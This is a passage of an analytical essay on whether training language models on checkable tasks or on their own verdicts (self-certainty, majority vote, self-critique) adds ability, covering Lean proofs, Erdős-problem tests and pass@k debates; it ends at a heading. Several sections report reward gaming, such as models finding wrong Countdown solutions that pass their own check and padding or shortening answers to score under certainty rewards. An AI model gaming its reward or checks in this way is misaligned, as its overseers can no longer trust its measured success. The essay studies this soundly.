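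The proof scores well because Lean can check it. Proofs in ordinary mathematical prose are harder to check. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents OpenAI's attempts at ten research problems, written in such prose, and notes that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. A developer who wanted to train on thousands of proofs like these would face some of the same difficulty as with essays.

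Wei also argues that preparation can make a task easier to check. With an answer key, checking a competition problem only requires comparing two numbers, and a good set of tests does much the same for code. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, separates problems that come with their own check, such as a coding task with tests, from those that need privileged information, such as the true answer. A model can practise on both, but an answer key can't confirm a discovery, because someone must already know the answer. A proof checker can confirm new results, so the strongest evidence for this view comes from formal proof.

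Neither kind of check exists for an essay's main qualities. A program could confirm that the essay's quotations are accurate and its sources exist, and training on those checks would be worthwhile, but they don't measure whether the argument is good.

Karpathy made the related claim in November 2025, in a passage reposted by Willison (2025), that neural networks automate what someone can verify, whereas older software automated what programmers could specify. His reason was that a model can practise a task if it can start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward for each. By 2026 he was more cautious about saying what AI will never do. According to Dubach's *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, he thinks that everything can be automated eventually and that verifiability mainly determines the order. He also says that models do well on whatever the laboratories chose to train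 them on, and gives the improvement in chess from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 as an example. Those remarks give some reason to doubt that general skill will follow by itself.

### One verdict for a long answer

In an October 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy also criticized the training method, comparing it to sucking supervision through a straw. The model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning and then receive a single score, which training applies to every token. If the model took three wrong turns before finding the right answer, the update makes those wrong turns more likely too.

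A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, and an average of 0.81 bits if the model is right a quarter of the time. Spread over 10,000 tokens of reasoning, 0.81 bits is less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per token. Pretraining, by contrast, compares the model's prediction with a real token at every position.

A model can learn from a reward based only on the final answer, but it needs many attempts. A mistake that lowers the chance of success will appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so over enough attempts training makes it rarer. DeepSeek's gains came from this kind of reward. But the reward doesn't correct a wrong step that has no effect on the final answer, or a passage that is merely confusing.

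### Learning from a proof checker

Formal proof reduces both problems because Lean checks every step, so a wrong argument can't pass by luck. AlphaProof, which is Silver and Sutton's main example, searched for proofs, trained on the ones Lean accepted, and then searched again, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search.

Unlike the rules of Go, which supply endless games, mathematics doesn't supply an endless list of statements worth proving. Asher (2025) wrote on the Lean community's forum that research groups had dealt with this by using software to translate large numbers of ordinary problems into Lean and then training on them with tree search, much as AlphaZero had trained on board games. A mistranslated problem can still be useful practice, because a proof of the mistranslated statement is still valid.

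DeepMind reported that AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and that a separate geometry program solved a fourth. Together they reached silver-medal standard. People had translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than the contestants had. Still, there was no doubt that the proofs were correct. By July 2025, Asher saw groups moving to a different approach, teaching general language models to write Lean and letting them check their steps as they go.

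### Open problems

A model that solves an open problem has produced something that wasn't in its training text, because open problems, unlike Olympiad problems, have no known solutions. Earlier company announcements gave reason for caution about such claims. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that an OpenAI vice president claimed in October 2025 that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found solutions that other people had already published.

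Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a more careful test. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main catalogue of Erdős problems, picked 68 that were open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. Each of five models got one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

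Epoch also made less systematic attempts with larger budgets, which brought Astra's total to five. All the attempts together used more than $220,000 of computing. Astra tended to repeat its successes when it tried the same problem again, and it disproved one problem in all six attempts. In another 172 attempts at the remaining problems, it solved none.

This is good evidence because Epoch fixed the problems in advance, counted the failures and didn't rely on the model's account of its own success. Its checker confirms that a submission proves the exact statement posed, uses only permitted axioms and is accepted by Lean's kernel. Having to write proofs in Lean also makes the test harder than the mathematics alone. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture in May 2026, the proof took 18 pages of prose, and a later version in Lean ran to 1.2 million lines.

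The two solutions in the official run soon looked like a low estimate of what AI could do. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. Many of the solutions came from a collection that OpenAI announced on 6 October in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The collection contained 722 manuscripts covering 372 groups of results, all by an unreleased model, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*.

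OpenAI hasn't published the model's failed attempts, so nobody outside the company can calculate a success rate. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, by OpenAI's account, the model tried and failed to solve thousands of other problems, and that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, has asked the company to release the failed attempts.

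### What outsiders have checked

About 42% of the main results in the October collection came with proofs in Lean. Anyone can rerun those proofs, so readers don't have to trust OpenAI. Human readers have to check the rest. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. That is 17 out of 722, but it counts only the errors found when very few people had read the papers. Sutherland expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

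Even a valid Lean proof establishes only the statement written in Lean. OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, came with a Lean proof. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code didn't match the argument in the paper. Hansen thinks the code contains a different solution. The proof may also not answer the intended question. Howlett (2026) writes in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that it seems to qualify for the million-dollar prize only through a disputed loophole.

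The claims have grown since October, and the outside checks vary a good deal:

- On 26 October OpenAI announced a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how fast any algorithm can solve certain logic problems. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a weaker bound than the paper's. He did not judge the proof.
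- The same day OpenAI claimed a proof that Yang–Mills theory, part of the basis of particle physics, exists in a rigorous mathematical sense. It has kept the 1,147 pages private while five physicists examine them, so for now this is only a claim.
- On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge said that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis. The Lean code runs to 17.4 million lines, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports. Nobody can read that much code, so confidence has to come from the checker and from a careful reading of the statement it proves.
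- On 23 November Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic's passed three independently written proof checkers, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026), which found no public record of a full review by mathematicians.
- A day later OpenAI claimed the exact exponent for the cost of multiplying large matrices, 9/4. Its Lean proof covers only circuits without division, a narrower result than the paper's, as iXBT's *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) explains.

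Some of these claims may fail, but the proofs that Epoch itself checked are enough to show that language models can go beyond what people have written when an exact check exists.

### From proofs to everything else

It is harder to show that training on checkable tasks gave the models this ability. Epoch notes that AI companies have disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive results. The agent in Epoch's test could also run Lean throughout each attempt, so it could use the checker to search for a solution, as well as being scored by it at the end. A model that only rarely has the right idea could solve an open problem this way. Researchers who compare models by pass@k disagree about whether the training adds ability or only makes rare successes more common.

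The ability would also have to spread to work that nobody can check. The October manuscripts are a revealing case because some of their qualities can be checked and others can't. One is a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard to solve even approximately, and it comes with a Lean certificate. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the first reaction of his wife Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that she couldn't read it without an AI's help, and its citations were often irrelevant. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the other manuscripts AI slop, though Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, thought the ones he looked at cited other people's work better.

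OpenAI describes the manuscripts as raw research data, so it may not have tried very hard to make them readable. But explaining an idea to a reader is close to what an essay has to do, and the system did it poorly even though it could apparently settle questions that specialists had failed to answer for decades. DeepSeek had earlier found a milder form of this problem in R1-Zero and fixed it with human examples and preferences.

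## Does learning from its own verdicts add ability or only confidence?

For most open-ended writing, the easiest way to get a verdict is to have the model judge its own work. Constitutional AI and self-rewarding models both did this, but they also relied on human ratings or on examples that people had checked. They therefore don't show whether a model can keep improving in a closed loop, where it receives prompts but no answers, labels or tools from outside. Researchers have mostly tested this with maths problems and logic puzzles. They withhold the answers during training and use them afterwards to measure what the model has learned, which they couldn't do with essays.

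### Rewarding certainty

One kind of internal reward pays the model for being sure of what it writes. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used a measure called self-certainty. At each position in an answer, the model has a probability distribution p over the next token. Self-certainty measures how far p is from the uniform distribution U, which gives every token the same probability:

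r(y) = average over the tokens of y of KL(U ‖ p)

With a vocabulary of V tokens, each position contributes −(1/V)·Σ log(V·pⱼ). If there were only two tokens, a 50/50 split would score 0, a 90/10 split 0.51 and a 99/1 split 1.61. The score is the same whichever of the two tokens is right.

Their method, Intuitor, is GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, with self-certainty in place of the answer key. They trained small Qwen2.5 models on 7,500 problems from the MATH collection, sampling seven answers to each, and compared the result with training on the true answers and on the model's own most common answer. These are the scores of the model with three billion parameters:

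| Test | Untrained | True answers | Most common answer | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 82.0% | 79.2% |
| MATH500 (harder maths) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 8.6% | 15.3% |
| AlpacaEval (general instructions, judged by GPT-4.1) | 3.7% | 6.9% | 6.2% | 7.1% |

In maths, rewarding a model for self-certainty worked nearly as well as rewarding it for matching the answer key, and in programming it worked better. Zhao and colleagues attribute the programming result to the reward covering all the reasoning instead of only the final answer. On AlpacaEval, the closest of these tests to open-ended writing, self-certainty had hardly any advantage over training with correct maths answers.

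The smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K rose from 0.2% to 71.1%. Before training, it mostly produced repetitive text. One short run of rewarding certainty is unlikely to have taught it school maths, so most of the rise probably came from getting it to write out solutions to problems it could already solve.

### Rewarding agreement

The other kind of internal reward depends on agreement among samples. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, had a model answer each question 64 times and treated the most common final answer as if it were correct:

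r(y) = 1 if y ends in the most common answer, and 0 otherwise

In test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), the model trains on the test questions without their answers. TTRL raised the score of a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, already specialised in maths, from 12.9% to 40.2% on the AIME 2024 competition and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. The model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 29.1% to 27.7%.

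In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), a model that learned only from its own majority vote became more accurate than its original vote. The untrained model's vote over 1,024 answers per question was right 50.8% of the time. After training, the model's single answers were right 68.1% of the time. (The paper names the test as AIME 2024, but 68.1% is the score that Zuo and colleagues report for AMC, an easier competition.) This couldn't happen if training changed the answers to each question separately. But the model uses the same weights for every question, so what it learns where the vote is right can change its answers to other questions, and the next vote is then more accurate.

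Zuo and colleagues also ask how the method can work on AIME, where the first votes were right on only 37% of the questions. They found that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct, because the wrong answers were so scattered that most of them didn't match the winning answer and correctly received 0. But rewards can be mostly correct and still train the model toward a wrong answer. Suppose that 11 of the 64 answers agree on the same mistake, three are right, and the other 50 are all different and wrong. Then 50 of the 64 rewards are correct, but only the 11 matching wrong answers are rewarded. The three right answers get 0, so training on this question makes the right answer rarer.

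Some of the improvement had little to do with mathematics. A smaller Qwen model scored 25.9% on the easiest of the five levels of MATH-500 and 36.3% on the middle one, which suggests that something other than difficulty was holding it back. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072. After training they averaged 624 tokens, and 71.2% were right. Learning to finish an answer is useful, but a model needs to learn it only once. (Qwen models have also gained on maths tests from random rewards, so even a bad vote might have helped.)

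### How repeated voting sharpens a model

The formula for training with a reward and a KL penalty shows where a closed loop leads. It multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and rescales. With β = 1 and a reward of 1 for the majority answer, each round multiplies the odds of that answer by e, or about 2.72. After k rounds they are

odds after k rounds = odds at the start · exp(k/β)

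Suppose that only two answers are in play and that each round starts from the model that the last one produced.

| Probability of the right answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it is the majority answer | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| When it is the minority answer | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.03 |

The reward is computed the same way in both rows, and nothing in the loop distinguishes them. If 70% of a test's questions are like the first row and 30% are like the second, the model's accuracy rises from 54% to 69% in three rounds and approaches 70%, the accuracy of its original majority vote. But over the same three rounds, the chance that ten attempts at a question of the second kind include a right answer falls from 99% to 28%.

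He and colleagues prove a general version. If the majority answer to a question never changes and each update makes it more likely, its probability tends to 1. With complete updates, the remaining probability is multiplied by about exp(−1/β) each round. The different ways of writing out the majority answer keep their relative frequencies. He and colleagues extend the analysis to certainty rewards, which also concentrate probability on what the model favoured at first. The theorem treats each question separately, so it doesn't rule out TTRL's gains beyond the majority vote.

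Three other papers on TTRL identify the same danger, that the model may learn from a wrong majority answer. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the most frequent answer isn't always right, particularly on complex problems, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that success depends on how reliable the model's own labels are. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows a popular wrong answer gaining votes round after round, and proposes using tools to correct the vote. That would probably work for arithmetic, but the model would no longer be learning only from its own verdicts.

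### Knowledge that is hard to reach by sampling

Sharpening can still be very useful. Huang, Block and colleagues, who introduced the term for this kind of training in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024), accept that a model can't create information it doesn't have. They argue that it can have "hidden knowledge", which is contained in its probabilities but rarely appears in ordinary samples.

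For example, suppose a model starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40%. After A there are ten equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 6%. After B one continuation has a probability of 90%, so that complete answer has a probability of 36%. A program that picks the most likely token at each step starts with A and produces a 6% answer. To find the 36% answer, it has to compare whole answers. Computing the probability of a given answer is easy, but no known method can efficiently find the most probable answer in the worst case.

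Huang, Block and colleagues tested this by sampling up to 50 answers and keeping the one to which the model gave the highest probability. Across six tasks and seven models, this often beat picking the likeliest token at each step, and fine-tuning on the selected answers made some of the improvement permanent. So the models' probabilities for whole answers contained information that their usual output didn't show. Like AlphaGo Zero's improvement, this one came from extra computation. But AlphaGo Zero's search was repeatedly checked against the rules of Go, while a model that consults only its own probabilities eventually has nothing more to learn from them. The paper's guarantees also require the model to give good answers a reasonable probability before training, unless training deliberately explores unlikely ones.

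### What happens when training goes on

Such a loop should improve a model at first and then either level off or make it worse. In one experiment, He and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters on about 17,000 maths problems, rewarding answers that matched the model's own most common answer, and compared it with the same model trained on the true answers. Early on, the two did about equally well on three competition tests, and the model trained on its own answers was sometimes ahead. Then its accuracy fell, while the share of its answers that agreed with the majority kept rising.

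They tried five internal rewards and varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of answers per question. Nearly every run eventually declined. With the most stable settings they found, majority voting lasted around 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. The KL penalty, which is meant to prevent this decline, delayed it by only about 40 steps. Using more votes per question sped up the decline. With 32 answers per question the run collapsed within 180 steps, but with eight or fewer it lasted a full pass. A larger vote identifies the model's most likely answer more reliably, so training also reinforces that answer faster.

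The rewards failed in different ways. One multiplied the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer, and the model learned to write very short answers, since every further token lowers the product. Others rewarded low average uncertainty per token, and the model filled its answers with repetition, which is easy to predict. Models trained with majority voting and self-certainty declined most slowly. In several runs, self-certainty caused hardly any collapse but also hardly any improvement, so it is the weakest case for the paper's claim that performance rises and then falls under every internal reward. Any of the certainty rewards would also push a model trained to write essays toward predictable prose, because predictable prose scores higher than surprising prose whether or not it is any good.

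He and colleagues also used one of the certainty rewards to train the model on 25 problems, one at a time. In 22 cases the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, right or wrong. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one changed from right to wrong.

They report that the starting model determines when collapse comes, defining the collapse step as the point where fewer than 1% of the rewards are correct. In a deliberately fast version of the test, seven models collapsed after 14 to 195 steps, and those that lasted longer also tended to gain more from ordinary training with true answers. A short closed-loop run can therefore be used to choose a model for further training, with less than a fifth of the tokens. The settings evidently affect the timing too, since one bad choice of batch size brought collapse within 20 steps, but they had much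 less effect on the order in which the models collapsed.

### Small sets and easy checks

Two results in the same paper don't fit the pattern of rise and fall. The first comes from an experiment that varied the number of training problems and kept the number of steps at 600. The model never collapsed with 32 or 128 problems and always collapsed with 512 or more. Training on the smaller sets changes the model less, and the KL divergence from the original model was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512. This may be why TTRL works as well as it does on AIME 2024, which has only 30 questions.

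They then picked 32 problems on which nearly all the majority votes were wrong. Training on those problems still raised scores on other tests. The training can't have taught the model the right answers, because it rewarded wrong ones. It probably changed how the model approaches problems, in ways that help where it already tends to favor correct answers. A developer could use this to adapt a model to a few dozen related tasks, but it is a poor basis for endless improvement.

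The second exception matters more for the idea that a model can judge its own work. In the Countdown puzzle, a player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 3, 5 and 9 to make 24 (3 × 5 + 9). The model wrote a solution, then checked whether it used the given numbers, included each exactly once and equaled the target. Its own verdict was the reward. About 200 training steps in, the verdicts became less accurate as the model found wrong solutions that passed its own check. Their accuracy then recovered, and the true success rate kept rising throughout. For a version of the model already trained to follow instructions, the success rate rose from just over 60% to over 80%.

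He and colleagues call this an external reward, even though the model does the checking, because the verdict depends on the puzzle's rules and not on the model's confidence. The label is debatable, but checking does differ from measuring confidence. Asking whether 3 × 5 + 9 equals 24 gives the model a new and easier problem, whose answer doesn't depend on which solution it was most likely to produce. Where judging is easier than producing, a model can improve for some time by learning from its own verdicts. The prompt for judging an essay can also list checks, such as whether the conclusion follows from the evidence, but applying them takes about as much skill as writing the essay well. Even in Countdown, the model without instruction training succeeded with one wording of the checklist and failed with another.

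### Knights and knaves

The easiest way to see how much improvement a closed loop misses is to compare it with training on true labels. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. If Ann says "Bob and I are both knaves", she must be a knave, because a knight couldn't say it. Her statement is therefore false, so Bob must be a knight. Every puzzle has exactly one solution, and puzzles with more people are harder.

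One model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and then judged each of them repeatedly. The researchers kept the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed, paired accepted ones with rejected ones, and trained the model to prefer the accepted ones. In a more elaborate version the model revised its rejected solutions in response to its own criticism, and in others it went through several rounds or moved from small puzzles to larger ones. Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, got these scores:

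| Training of Gemma 3 4B | 2–3 people | 6–8 people | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0% | 10.3% | 31.0% |
| Own verdicts, one round | 70.9% | 17.5% | 40.7% |
| Own verdicts, with revision | 75.8% | 17.1% | 42.2% |
| Own verdicts, three rounds | 75.2% | 19.7% | 44.1% |
| Own verdicts, small puzzles then larger | 76.2% | 20.6% | 44.8% |
| True labels, one round | 78.4% | 21.4% | 46.6% |
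| Own verdicts, then true labels | 80.8% | 29.8% | 53.3% |
| True labels, two rounds | 84.2% | 28.2% | 53.3% |

Most of the gain from self-training came in the first round. The later figures are somewhat inflated, because each is the best result from four settings for how much the verdicts had to agree. After three rounds, the other settings gave between 40.4% and 42.6%.

In the last two rows, a model trained on its own verdicts and then on true labels scored the same as a model trained twice on true labels, so its own verdicts fully replaced the first round of labels. They were little use as a second round. A model scored 46.6% after one round of true labels, and between 45.4% and 48.0% after further training on its own verdicts. This is what we would expect if the first round, from either source, mainly brings out what the model can already do. On puzzles with six to eight people, a second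 round of true labels helped far more than anything the model could do alone.

The results depended on the model's size. The version with one billion parameters gained nothing from revising its own work, and often made correct solutions wrong. The version with 12 billion rose from 47.5% to 52.8%, nearly matching the 53.6% it reached with true labels. But the 53.6% came from a single round of labels. The smaller model gained almost seven points from a second round, which might have widened the gap for the 12-billion model as well.

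Qi and colleagues then trained on a broader set of prompts, including proofs and science questions that can't be checked automatically. The smaller Gemma model improved by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on problems with tables, and stayed level on GSM8K. The researchers suspect that its verdicts were less reliable on free-form answers, where a flawed argument can look plausible, but they couldn't confirm this without an answer key. Self-training on the puzzles also made single attempts more likely to be right, but barely changed the share of puzzles solved at least once in 32 attempts. Both results suggest that self-training added confidence more than ability, and the first comes from the material most like open-ended text.

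### Criticism from the model, reward from the key

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) reports more lasting gains. Wu and Raghunathan noticed that a model often can't find the flaw in its own plausible solution, but can when it also sees a correct one. So they had a model criticise solutions with the correct one in view, and trained a second copy to give the same criticism without it. Qwen3-8B then used the copy's criticism to revise its own attempts for up to 20 rounds.

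The model had failed all 32 attempts at every problem in one set and had succeeded less than a fifth of the time on the other. With the trained critic, its final answers were correct on 5.5% of the first set and 27.4% of the second, compared with 20.6% on the second set with an untrained critic. Untrained critics' scores for the solutions rose from round to round, but accuracy did not improve.

The researchers next took a model that had stopped improving under ordinary training against answer keys and trained it further while showing it the critic's comments. Its scores on first attempts, before any criticism, rose from 36.7% to 47.7% on the easier set and from 10.7% to 14.7% on the harder one. Spending the same effort on more ordinary training produced no improvement.

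The critic learned from reference solutions and the reward still came from the true answers, so this isn't a closed loop. In one variation, the model criticised itself and never saw a reference solution. Its first attempts across both sets still improved from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with the trained critic. Most of the gain at that stage therefore came from the model's own comments, as long as an answer key decided which revisions to reward. A model's criticism of its own work seems to be much more useful for suggesting revisions than for deciding which ones are correct.

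In open-ended writing, a model could use an excellent essay on the same subject as a reference when criticising a draft. But a good essay needn't resemble the reference, and writing has no equivalent of the answer key. Wu and Raghunathan leave open whether the method extends beyond problems with checkable answers. They also ran only one round of it, so nobody knows yet how soon its gains would level off.

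### Training again and again on generated text

Even without a reward, a loop can go wrong. If a developer trains each new model only on text from the previous one, rare things disappear. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described this in 2024 under the name of model collapse, and Qi and colleagues cite it as one of the known hazards of learning from self-generated data. (He and colleagues use the same words for the failure of training under an internal reward, which is a different process.)

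Random sampling can remove rare ideas even when a model has learned their frequencies perfectly. Suppose an idea appears in one of N documents, and the model writes N new ones. The chance that none of them contains the idea is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% for any large N. The idea is then missing from the next model's training data, and that model has no way to recover it. Each idea's expected frequency stays the same, but random losses add up. After 100 generations, the variance in a fairly common idea's frequency is about 100 times what it is after one.

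Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that this happens because each generation's text replaces the data before it, and that developers can prevent it by adding the generated text to the original instead. In the same simple model, if every generation adds N documents, the tenth batch is only a tenth of the total and can shift a frequency only a tenth as far. The variances then add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on, which stays below 1.65 times the variance of a single sample however many generations follow. Developers do keep their old data, so the most alarming version of model collapse is fairly easy to avoid, although avoiding it doesn't make the mixture any better than the original text.

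To improve on that text, a developer has to filter the answers, which reweights them as a model's own grades did in the measurement of the generation-verification gap. In the earlier example, filtering raised the share of right answers from 40% to 64%. If each new model trains on the accepted answers and the filter stays equally accurate, the next two rounds raise the share to 83% and then 93%. If the filter accepts 30% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones, the share falls from 40% to 20%, 9% and then 3% over three rounds. Filtering by the model's own opinion only reuses information the model already has, whereas a proof checker or an answer key adds new information each round.

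For essays, small biases in the filter would matter more than outright mistakes. Suppose 30% of a model's essays open with a sweeping statement about the modern world, and the filter accepts 60% of those and 50% of the rest. After ten rounds, 73% of the essays would open that way.

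## Does training on checkable tasks add ability, and does it spread?

A program that checks answers gives a model information that its own judgments of its answers lack, so training with such a program might do more than make the model more confident. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model to solve new kinds of problems or only makes it reliable at problems it could already solve occasionally. They also disagree about whether any improvement in mathematics or code carries over to essays, advice and research.

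### One attempt or a hundred

Researchers usually study the first dispute with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

and pass@k is the average of this over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, the measure shows which problems a model can solve at all if it keeps trying.

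Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@100. Suppose a test has five easier problems and five harder ones, with these chances of success per attempt:

| | Easier problems | Harder problems | pass@1 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 3% | 21.5% | 97.6% |
| After training | 80% | 0.1% | 40.1% | 54.8% |

Accuracy has nearly doubled, but a hundred attempts now solve only about half of the problems. The harder problems are vulnerable because the model rarely solves them during training. If training samples eight answers to a problem that the model solves 3% of the time, all eight are wrong 78% of the time. GRPO then gets no signal from that problem, but it keeps strengthening whatever works on the easier ones. Because the same weights produce the answers to both, those updates can also change the answers to the harder problems. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*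 (2026), where RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, predicts that the losses fall mainly on such borderline problems, which the original model solved only occasionally.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen and Llama models with versions trained with verifiable rewards, on tests of mathematics, programming and reasoning about images. The trained models were better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them somewhere between tens and hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of science and maths questions, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

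On the AIME 2024 competition, the base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's written solutions, though the researchers checked this on only two problems. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning comes from the base model and can't go beyond it.

Changing the training method made little difference. Six algorithms gave similar results, and sampling 32 answers per problem instead of 8 helped only slightly. A KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse. Raising the sampling temperature to restore variety recovered only part of the loss.

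Training on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, widened the range of problems a model could solve. A Qwen model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning beat its base model at every k that Yue and colleagues tested, whereas rewarding the model's own successes had narrowed the range. This difference fits the formula for training with a reward, which can only multiply the probabilities of answers the model already gives. But it doesn't rule out that more training with a reward could have led to the same solutions. Single-attempt accuracy after reward training stayed more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, so the algorithms were evidently far from making full use of what the base model could already do.

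### Lucky guesses

One objection to these results is that a model given many attempts has many chances to reach the right answer by bad reasoning. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would hit the right one at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) therefore proposes counting only the problems that a model gets right in at least a set share, τ, of its attempts. In the example above, the trained model is credited with five problems at either τ = 50% or τ = 2%, while the base model's count rises from none to ten. The choice of τ depends on whether we want to know what a model does reliably or what it can occasionally find.

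In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. They had a smaller model check the reasoning several times and inspected some of its verdicts by hand. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed well ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, even with 1,024 attempts. The 2025 result is more convincing because the competition took place after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less clear on two easier tests, and there was none on Minerva.

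They also proved that a reward for right answers tends to favour sound reasoning. Let s be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the chance that unsound reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With enough attempts per question, the average advantage that GRPO gives to an attempt is

sound reasoning: (1 − s)(α − β)/σ

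unsound reasoning: −s(α − β)/σ

In the earlier example, a model reasons soundly 30% of the time and otherwise guesses among five options. The average advantage is 1.13 for sound reasoning and −0.48 for guessing, even though a fifth of the guesses earn the reward. Lucky guesses slow the improvement but don't reverse it, as long as α is larger than β.

This is a good answer to the worry that training mainly rewards luck, but a weaker one to Yue and colleagues. A model that reasons soundly 60% of the time instead of 30% may still be using only the reasoning it had before. Yue and colleagues also read the solutions to the hardest problems each model could solve. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. The same reversal appeared in programming, where a model can hardly guess its way through a full set of unit tests.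 Guessing probably exaggerates the base models' lead in mathematics, but it doesn't explain all of it.

### ProRL and longer training

Another reply, made in *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), is that the training was too short and too narrow. As Wen and colleagues summarise it, earlier experiments often trained on one subject, usually mathematics, and stopped before the model had explored much. ProRL trained a small model for much longer and periodically reset the reference for the KL penalty to the current model, which let the policy move further from its starting point. It reported new patterns of reasoning but acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

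Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, tested ProRL's models question by question. Four of the researchers had worked on ProRL itself, so they had no obvious reason to want it to fail. They gave the second ProRL model and its base model the same large number of attempts at each question, usually thousands, and recorded which questions each solved at least once:

| | ProRL model solved it | ProRL model didn't |
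|---|---|---|
| Base model solved it | 2,388 | 175 |
| Base model didn't | 48 | 793 |

After training, the model solved 48 questions it had missed before and missed 175 it had solved before. Some of these changes are surely noise, because a model that solves a problem on average once in 5,000 attempts has a 44% chance of missing it in 4,096. But noise alone should produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance needs another explanation. Every other trained model tested, up to 14 billion parameters, also had more losses than gains, although the numbers were small for the largest models.

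The training was more useful than the totals suggest. On a hard puzzle about colouring graphs, the ProRL model was right on 96% of single attempts and the base model on 12%, though both solved every question within 2,048 attempts. On a puzzle about counting legs, the ProRL model scored 28% to the base model's 4% on a single attempt, but 30% to its 40% after 1,024 attempts. Few users would ask a model the same question a thousand times, and those who did couldn't pick out the right answer without a checker. For someone who wants a good essay today, the gain on a single attempt matters more than the loss over many attempts, though that loss matters to a developer who hopes that training will keep discovering things.

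### Why the average can fall while a model learns

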